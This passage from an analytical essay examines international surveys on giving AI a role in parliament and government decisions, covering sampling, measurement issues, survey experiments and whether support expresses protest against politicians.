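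"National parliamentarians" also do different jobs in different countries. A British or American legislator represents one district, so giving that seat to an algorithm deprives some voters of their own representative. Spanish voters choose between party lists, so few may feel they would lose anyone in particular. Oscar Jonsson, one of the survey's main researchers, similarly said in a CNBC article that few people know their member of parliament or what that member does. However, the electoral system can't fully explain the differences in support. The French also elect one member per district, and 52% of them were in favour, while the Dutch vote for party lists and only 44% were.

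China's results are the hardest to compare with those of other countries. Chinese citizens don't directly elect the National People's Congress, which has nearly 3,000 members and usually meets in full once a year, so replacing some members with an algorithm would take little influence from voters. In the same survey, 81% of Chinese respondents were willing to vote by smartphone in elections, but it isn't clear which elections they had in mind.

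### Caution about politics

People in China may also hesitate to criticise officials to a company that has their contact details. This could push the 75% either way, because support for the algorithm could look like criticism of the current members or like enthusiasm for a technology that the government promotes. Chinese respondents said "I don't know" much less often than Europeans on two questions about technology. On facial recognition 3% did, compared with 17% of Europeans, and on smartphone voting 4% did, compared with 11%. But 31% of Chinese respondents gave that answer when asked whether they preferred the European Union or the United States as a partner. One possible reason is that people in China feel they should have a view on technology that their government promotes, and the safest view is probably a positive one.

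A pollster could use a list experiment to measure support without any respondent revealing their own answer. A random half of the sample sees three harmless proposals, and each person reports only how many they favour. The other half sees the same three plus the proposal to give seats to AI. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, the difference of 0.5 means about half the public favours giving seats to AI. No pollster appears to have tried this on AI in government.

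### Who the panels reach

IE University recruited its respondents from opt-in panels and matched the samples to each population only by age and sex. Who joins such a panel depends on who is online, and the online population differs far more between China and Sweden than between Sweden and Germany.

A much larger survey gives an idea of the distortion. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, questioned through online panels. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The share of respondents with a university degree was 87% in India, 78% in Nigeria, 76% in China and 31% in Germany.

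Pew interviewed people in India face to face and reached a very different group from the online survey, in which 76% of Indian respondents were willing to trust AI systems. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), only 14% of its Indian respondents had heard a lot about AI, 35% had heard nothing at all, and 19% gave no answer.

The differences between countries held after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. That adjustment compares people of similar age and education, but it can't show what people who never go online think. This problem is probably smaller for the European countries IE University surveyed, since a larger share of Europeans can join an online panel. I expect panel coverage to distort IE University's Chinese result most.

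### Testing whether answers mean the same thing

A set of questions has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude would, on average, give the same answers whichever country they live in. Thermometers are a useful analogy. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers put a set of rooms in the same order from coldest to warmest. If one room has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Kelvin thermometer, you can compare how much the rooms have warmed, because the degrees are the same size. To tell from the readings which room is warmer, you need thermometers that also share a zero.

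Comparing average support between countries requires that people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, in each country. To test this, researchers ask several questions about the attitude, fit one statistical model to every country, and check whether it fits much worse when it has to treat the questions identically everywhere. IE University asked only one question about giving seats to AI, so nobody can run this test on its results.

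Anchoring vignettes work even with a single question. The pollster describes invented cases and has people rate them on the scale they use for their own view. Suppose two people say how much influence AI should have in government, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal), and rate two invented countries on the same scale:

| | Respondent in Madrid | Respondent in London |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summarises bills and parliament decides | 3 | 1 |
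| An AI writes the budget and parliament can only accept or reject it | 5 | 4 |
| The influence they want AI to have | 3 | 2 |

The respondent in London wants AI to have more influence than the one in Madrid does, although their answers taken at face value suggest the opposite. The respondent in Madrid wants no more than an AI that summarises bills, while the one in London wants something beyond that. The method assumes that both picture the same thing when they read the invented cases, or vignettes, and that they judge their own wishes by the same standard. No poll on AI in government appears to have included vignettes.

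The simplest way to avoid national differences in response style is to ask people to choose between answers. Harzing reports that these differences disappeared when people ranked answers in order of preference. IE University's questions on welfare and visas are similar to ranking, since respondents in every country had to pick a human or an AI.

The countries ranked in mostly the same order across the questions. Support for AI on welfare was still highest in China, Spain, Italy and Estonia, and lowest in Britain and the Netherlands. The gap between Spain and Britain shrank from 35 points on parliament to 19 on welfare and 13 on visas, partly because support was lower everywhere on the last two. American support was 11 points below the European average on parliament, but level with it on welfare and 2 points above it on visas, so American opposition seems to concern the legislature more than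 AI decisions in general.

This check doesn't test the samples, because the same panel members answered all the questions. To test the samples, we need surveys that reached people in other ways.

### Surveys in more countries

Few studies have compared countries. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 10.4% covered several countries and 28.3% were about the United States. The largest international surveys measure feelings about AI rather than support for AI in government. They can show whether people in a country are unusually positive or negative about AI, but not whether they want it to make government decisions.

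The 2019 World Risk Poll has the widest coverage, but it predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Gallup interviewed random samples totaling 154,195 people in 142 countries, by telephone or face to face, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, found that 59% of people in China expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected it to mostly harm. The corresponding figures were 38% and 43% in Europe, 41% and 47% in North America, and 26% and 49% in Latin America. The typical response rate was 6% in North America and 80% in Middle and Western Africa, so random samples have problems too.

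Pew's 2025 survey covered 25 countries, but not China. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the others, and used randomly recruited panels in the United States and Australia (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Outside the United States, it interviewed 28,333 people, or about 1,180 per country, nearly five times as many per country as IE University.

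The table sets IE University's results beside the two recent surveys. Gillespie and colleagues scored trust in AI systems from 1 to 7.

| Country | In favour of AI seats, 2021 | Trust in AI, 2024–25 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | Trust own country to regulate AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 5.0 | not surveyed | not surveyed |
| Spain | 66% | 4.3 | 39% | 55% |
| Italy | 59% | 3.9 | 50% | 37% |
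| Estonia | 56% | 4.0 | not surveyed | not surveyed |
| Poland | 55% | 3.8 | 37% | 53% |
| France | 52% | 3.5 | 35% | 47% |
| Sweden | 47% | 3.7 | 31% | 55% |
| Germany | 46% | 3.5 | 29% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 3.6 | 34% | 68% |
| United States | 40% | 3.8 | 50% | 44% |
| Britain | 31% | 3.9 | 39% | 57% |

### Differences that recur

Every survey that included China found warm attitudes towards AI there, whether respondents joined an online panel or Gallup picked them at random. A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't be the main reason, because it would raise Chinese scores for both the benefits and the risks of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that, compared with the United States, China scored higher on benefits (3.7 against 3.1 out of 5) but lower on risks (3.1 against 3.4). Respondents' caution about politics could still have affected all of these surveys.

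Americans were also wary in the IE University poll, the World Risk Poll and Pew's survey. In Pew's survey, the United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were mainly concerned. But Americans were close to the middle of the richer countries on trust in AI.

### Differences that don't

The evidence for southern European enthusiasm about AI is much weaker. In 2019 Neudert and colleagues found high scepticism in Spain, Portugal and Greece, and in 2025 half of Italians were more concerned than excited. Gillespie and colleagues' data suggest that part of the apparent enthusiasm comes from how people tend to answer surveys. Respondents in Spain, Italy, Greece and Portugal rated AI's benefits about 0.4 points higher than those in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain, but also rated its risks about 0.2 points higher. When people weighed benefits against risks in one question,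 the southern lead was only about half as large, after adjusting for that question's longer scale.

Italians may have backed the algorithm because they distrust their politicians. In the eight European countries in both surveys, support for AI seats tended to be higher where fewer people trusted their own country to regulate AI, with a correlation of −0.46. With only eight countries, and four years between the surveys, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Britain doesn't fit the pattern well, since its trust was close to Spain's but its support was less than half as high.

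How resistant Germans appear to AI depends on the question asked. They were among the least trusting of AI in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, but only 29% were mainly concerned about it in Pew's, one of the lowest shares in Europe.

The way a survey counts answers can create differences between countries. Gillespie and colleagues counted only answers above the midpoint as trust, so a country where many people choose the midpoint looks distrustful. Japan had the second-lowest share of people willing to trust AI, at 28%, although its average score of 3.5 equalled those of Germany and France.

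In India, Nigeria and Brazil, the enthusiasm comes mainly from online panels. In the online survey, 79% of Nigerians were willing to trust AI, but Pew's interviewers found slightly more who were mainly concerned (24%) than mainly excited (20%). Brazilians scored 4.4 out of 7 for trust, and more than three quarters of Brazilian participants in Meta's 2023 discussions thought AI had a positive impact, but in Pew's survey 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Some of the difference comes from the change of question, because people can trust a tool and still worry about its effects. Gillespie and colleagues also found that 75% of Brazilians were worried about AI, up from about half two years earlier.

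Comparing age groups within a country avoids many of these problems, since both groups read the same translation and live under the same parliament. Young people were more favourable to AI in all three recent surveys. Among Europeans in the IE University poll, more than 60% of those aged 25 to 34 favoured giving parliamentary seats to AI, while most people over 55 were against it. In 18 of 25 countries, Pew found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, which could exaggerate the age gap in opt-in panels, but they can't explain it in Pew's face-to-face interviews.

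## Does a yes mean that people want AI to decide?

In 2021, 31% of Britons told IE University that they favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked British adults more directly whether they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" (*Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025). Nearly four in five gave the lowest answer on the scale.

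The different questions probably explain more of the gap than any change in British opinion over the three years. Someone could have said yes in IE University's poll because they wanted an AI to decide, thought parliament had too many members, or were annoyed with politicians. To tell these people apart, researchers have to specify what the AI would do and test how support changes as they vary its role.

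### Support falls as AI gets more authority

Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in Britain through YouGov's online panel and in Japan through Rakuten Insight's panel. They asked people to think about how AI would advance over the next few years, then to rate possible uses of it from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). Besides the question on delegation, they asked about assistance, worded as "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports the answers to two more questions from the same surveys, on administrative work.

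| What AI would do | Average support, Britain | Average support, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Help members of parliament take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Take decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls at every step in both countries, and only routine tasks in Japan score above the midpoint of 3. Almost half of British respondents gave the lowest rating even to AI that helps members of parliament.

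The British average for delegation is too low for many people to have supported it. If 79% chose 1, the other 21% must have averaged about 2.9 for the overall average to be 1.40, so even those who didn't reject the idea outright leaned slightly against it on average. At most about one in ten can have chosen 4 or 5. The surveys used opt-in panels, but this is close to the 4% of Americans in a random-sample Pew survey who wanted AI to play a big role in governing.

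The averages leave out anyone who skipped one of the questions in the analysis or answered "don't know". That removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one, so the people who remain probably have firmer views than the public as a whole.

Some of the drop from assistance to delegation may come from the wording. The question on assistance assumes that the AI would lead to better decisions, while the question on delegation mentions robots. But the two questions on administration differ only in whether the tasks are "simple routine" or "complex", and support was still lower for complex tasks, by 0.49 points in Britain and 0.33 in Japan.

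The gap between Britain and Japan is harder to interpret because Japanese respondents choose the midpoint unusually often in surveys, which would raise a low average and make the four Japanese figures look more alike. The order of the four uses within each country is therefore better evidence than the gap between countries.

The German results follow the same order. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2023) asked 1,115 people from an online panel about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing as a candidate in elections. Respondents first read a short text listing real cases in which AI can assist or even replace professionals, and were asked to bear in mind that the technology would probably advance. This introduction is more favorable to AI than those in most polls, and the reminder about future progress resembles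 the Heartland poll's condition that AI continues to improve.

Even so, only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint. Support was very low for AI that makes decisions in place of politicians or competes with them for votes, and König notes that 10% of respondents had scores of 3 or higher. In IE University's poll, 46% of Germans had favoured giving seats to an algorithm. König suspects that some of these Germans were unhappy with politics and simply wanted a smaller parliament.

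### The same budget from a different decision-maker

In these surveys, people rated several uses in a row, and they may have rated the more drastic ones lower partly to look consistent. Researchers can avoid this with a vignette experiment, in which each participant reads one short description of a situation and the researchers vary one part of it at random.

For an experiment on European Union decisions published in 2020, researchers recruited 572 people from a German panel of unpaid volunteers in April 2019 and had them read about 250 words on how the EU sets its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decide alone. Another read that an algorithm decides alone, using all available data to reach the best result. A third read that politicians choose among the algorithm's suggestions. Everyone saw the same chart of how the money was divided.

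The participants then rated the process and the budget from 1 to 5. The table shows how far each arrangement with an algorithm scored above or below politicians deciding alone.

| What participants rated | Algorithm decides alone | Politicians choose among its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and be heard | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
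| The budget will reach its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| I accept and agree with the budget | −0.35 | about 0 |

Participants rated an algorithm slightly worse at reaching the budget's goals, although the researchers had expected them to rate it better. They also agreed less with an identical budget when an algorithm had drawn it up. When politicians had the last word, only the rating for taking part showed a statistically significant drop.

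The volunteers were better educated than the German public, so their average ratings may differ from the public's. But each group contained the same kind of people and saw only one arrangement. Neither the sample nor a wish to look consistent can therefore explain the differences between the groups.

### Better service, less control

Wuttke and colleagues' British experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions helps to explain why people might resist an AI that works well. Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust in government to 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, from 3.21 when humans did the work. It also strengthened the feeling that people are losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points. Participants seem to have believed that the service would improve but still disliked losing control.

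When the description added a risk, trust in government fell below its level in the human version. The feeling of losing control was 1.2 to 1.3 points stronger than in the human version, whether the risk was dependence on the AI, decisions that people couldn't properly contest, or a lack of transparency. In the dependence version, 81.6% of participants scored above the midpoint for loss of control, compared with 45.4% in the human version. Wuttke and colleagues found these effects in all three areas.

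A trial run with 301 people also tested whether participants had taken in the particular risk they read about. Those who read about dependence agreed 1.57 points more strongly that the government could no longer work without AI. Those who read that decisions were hard to contest were 0.90 points less confident that they could challenge unfair treatment by the state. The answers therefore reflected the content of each text, not just a general dislike of bad news.

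The AI in these descriptions did routine work. A legislature run by AI would raise the same worries about dependence and contesting decisions much more strongly, so the experiment probably understates the reaction people would have to one after thinking it over.

### What people trade for human control

Researchers can use a conjoint experiment to see which safeguards matter most to people. Participants choose between invented options that differ in several features. Because a computer sets each feature at random, researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice.

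For *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019. Each person chose five times between two systems for handling work visas, and five times between two systems for residents' parking permits. Half of the participants considered parking rules that left officials little discretion, and the other half considered rules that left them a lot. All the systems used AI, but they differed in accuracy, cost, the chance to appeal and how much of the decision the algorithm made.

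The table shows how each feature changed the share of people choosing a system, in percentage points, averaged over all the other features. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 or 3 points.

| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 per application, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
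| No appeal against decisions | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

People cared much less about officials' share of the decision than about accuracy, cost or the right to appeal. Horvath and colleagues also expected people to be more willing to accept an expensive or inaccurate system if officials played a larger part, but found little evidence of that. Where officials had wide discretion, people slightly preferred them to make only a quarter of the decision, perhaps because a rule seemed fairer than an official's judgement, but this effect is small enough to be chance.

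For permits, many people seem content without a human decision-maker if the decision is right and they can have it overturned when it isn't. But nobody could choose a system without AI, and an official handled the application even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so the experiment can't show how many people wanted AI involved at all. Laws also differ from permits because citizens who object to a law can vote out the people who passed it. If an AI were in charge, they would lose that remedy unless someone designed a replacement.

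People's willingness to trade accuracy for speed depends on whether the errors would affect them. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes three surveys with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Researchers asked whether people would accept faster AI decisions on welfare claims if the AI also wrongly rejected more of them. Many would accept a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but people who received benefits were more reluctant. Support for AI in welfare may therefore come disproportionately from people who will never submit a claim.

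When researchers ask how much say AI should have alongside humans, people tend to be sceptical without wanting to exclude it entirely. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three studies in Britain, in which people wanted AI to carry considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give input and advice, and found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

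### Could people be answering at random?

Some people do invent opinions on the spot, but random answers can't produce a pattern like this one. Random picks from a five-point scale average 3 whatever the question is, so they pull every average towards 3 and make the answers about different uses of AI look more alike.

The British results set a limit on how many people can have answered this way. If a share r of people choose at random and everyone else gives the lowest answer, the average is:

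average = 1 + 2r

An average of 1.40 gives an r of 20%, and the true share must be lower if anyone sincerely chose 2 or more. The same calculation for Japan allows up to 60%, so we can conclude much less from the Japanese figures about how carefully people answered.

Random choices also weaken the effects measured in a conjoint experiment, because people who choose at random pick each option half the time. If 30% of participants chose at random, the 18-point effect of accuracy on visa systems would be about 26 points among the rest. Only 479 of the 2,143 participants in that survey passed all three attention checks. Horvath and colleagues got consistent but less precise results when they kept only the more attentive participants.

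In König's data, the six German questions form a strong Mokken scale, which means that people who accept a drastic use of AI usually accept the milder ones too. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern. A tendency to agree with everything could, because people who agree with everything accept the mild and drastic uses alike. But that tendency would raise support for all six uses by a similar amount, so it can't explain why support falls as AI's authority grows.

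In Britain, people with a university degree were more likely than others to support AI that helps members of parliament, but less likely to support AI that replaces MPs. A general liking for AI, or a habit of choosing high numbers, would have raised support for both. Pew's respondents also distinguished sharply between areas of government, and participants in the Global Dialogues distinguished between decisions with higher and lower stakes.

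People could answer this way without having thought about AI in government before, by applying a general principle to a new question. The pattern is good evidence that people respond to what the question proposes, but weaker evidence that they would give the same answer after a month of debate.

The polls with the highest support don't show it falling consistently as the AI's power grows. In the Heartland poll, support was nearly the same for AI running policy as for AI commanding armies. IE University's European respondents were more willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament than to let an AI decide their own welfare payments. Many respondents in these polls were probably reacting to something other than how much power the AI would have.

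### Is support a protest against politicians?

Some of the people who run or comment on these polls think that respondents who say yes to AI are complaining about the politicians in charge. Diego Rubio gave this explanation for IE University's result in 2019, and Robert Wyllie said much the same about the Heartland poll. If they are right, the people who trust government least should be the most eager to hand its decisions to AI.

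Pickering and colleagues tested the link between trust in government and support for AI by comparing people of similar age, sex, education and political outlook. The table shows how much higher support was, on the 1-to-5 scale, for each extra point of trust on a 1-to-7 scale. The second figure in each cell is also adjusted for people's views of AI in general.

| What AI would do | Britain | Japan |
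|---|---|---|
| Help members of parliament | +0.10, then +0.05 | +0.08, then +0.06 |
| Take decisions for politicians | +0.02, then −0.01 | +0.05, then +0.03 |

If support were a protest against politicians, people who trust the government less should be clearly more willing to let AI decide. In Japan, people who trust the government more are more willing to let AI decide. In Britain, the relationship is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In both countries, people with more trust are also more likely to support AI that assists politicians, which makes sense because they have more reason to want those politicians well advised.

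The British figures are consistent with some protest answers, but not many. If protesters choose 4 where they would otherwise have chosen 1, the less trusting half of the public could contain at most about four more protesters in every hundred people than the more trusting half, allowing for the margin of error. That many protesters could be a large part of the small group of Britons who support delegation, but they are far too few to produce results like 41% or 51%.

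Distrust of government may also push support for AI both up and down, and these effects may cancel out. A person who distrusts the government may like the idea of removing politicians but still suspect any AI that the government buys, trains or switches on. Biały and colleagues found in their review that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI systems they use. *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* reports a similar finding from interviews with 20 people who saw a prototype welfare service. Their attitudes were generally positive, partly because they had high trust in government and partly because humans were involved.

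König tested more directly whether support for AI is a form of protest. The German survey measured satisfaction with democracy, trust in five institutions, and alienation from politicians whom respondents saw as not representing ordinary people. Alienation had no detectable link with support for any of the uses of AI. People who thought politics should carry out the single true will of the people, a core populist idea, were less willing than others to let AI replace politicians. König concluded that support for AI doesn't seem to express political discontent.

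The same data contain some evidence for the protest explanation. Germans who were less satisfied with how democracy works were slightly more willing to have AI take politicians' decisions, and so were those with low trust in institutions when König tested trust separately from the other measures of discontent. Dissatisfaction was not linked to greater support for AI as an assistant or administrator. This pattern fits a protest, since only delegation takes decisions away from politicians, but the link was weak.

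Pickering and colleagues also found more support for both assistance and delegation among right-leaning Britons. They speculate that conservatives may associate AI with economic growth. The survey took place four months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, so some of these respondents may have been expressing disappointment with the election result. But the comparison adjusts for trust in government, which should capture much of that disappointment.

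The American results fit poorly with the idea that people are protesting against whoever holds office. Conservatives in the Heartland poll backed AI control of policy about twice as often as liberals, although a Republican was president and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Donald Kendal's explanation, that conservatives are more cynical about institutions in general, fits this result better. Careless respondents who always clicked the first answer could also have produced the pattern.

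Whether people use a poll answer to protest may depend on the question as well as on the person. König asked people to rate uses of AI, as did Pickering and colleagues, and neither study mentioned dissatisfaction with politicians. The Heartland question mentioned it just before proposing to take power away from lawmakers, and IE University's proposal combined an algorithm with a cut in the number of parliamentarians. People who are angry with politicians could say yes to either proposal without consequences for themselves. The neutral surveys may have found little protest because they gave people little opportunity to express it.

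A pollster could test whether support is a protest against politicians by first measuring trust in them, then showing the Heartland preamble to a random half of the sample. If the preamble raised support mainly among distrustful people, protest would explain the increase. If it raised support equally among everyone, the more likely cause would be people's tendency to agree when a question presents only one side.

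### Rule by experts and strong leaders

Pollsters found support for alternatives to elected politicians long before they asked about AI. König cites a study of survey data from 2008 on having experts make decisions instead of politicians. The share of people who viewed this positively ranged from 20% to 90% across the 27 countries then in the EU, and it was above half in 19 of them.

Support for rule by experts shrinks when researchers require a consistent set of views. In a later study of nine European democracies, committed supporters ranged from 6.5% of people in Germany to 19% in Greece. Similarly, IE University found 51% support for an algorithm in parliament, but only a few per cent of people want AI to decide when asked directly. Other research that König cites suggests that people like experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the decisions, and they see AI in much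 the same way.

In the British studies of how much weight AI should carry, people also thought that both AI and human experts contribute more to the quality of results than to fair procedures or to citizens' influence over decisions.

König found that people who believed experts should find the best policies for everyone were no more willing than others to let AI replace politicians. This may be because they picture human experts when asked about experts.

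Support for replacing politicians was also higher among people who think politics should deliver whatever most citizens currently want, and among people who were happy to leave politics to professional politicians and not be bothered with it. The protest explanation doesn't fit the second group well, because its members seem to want less to do with politics rather than revenge on politicians. People who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were the most opposed to letting AI decide.

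These views had little effect on support for AI as an administrator or adviser, where general optimism about AI was the best predictor. For AI that replaces politicians, the effect of optimism was less than half as large. So a person can be enthusiastic about AI and still see a reason not to let it replace politicians, and a pollster who asks only whether AI would do a good job will miss that reason.

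Pollsters have also asked for decades about rule by a strong leader who can ignore parliament. Pew asked versions of these questions in 38 countries in 2017. In the typical country, about a quarter of people thought rule by such a leader would be a good way to govern, and about half thought the same of rule by experts. Many people who give these answers also say that representative democracy is good, so approving of an alternative doesn't mean that they want to abolish elections.

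Polls on AI would be easier to interpret if pollsters asked the same people, in random order, to rate government by elected representatives, by experts, by a strong leader and by an AI. If a quarter of them approved of the AI and mostly the same people approved of the leader, most of the support for AI would reflect a general openness to alternatives to parliament, and little of it would be specific to AI.
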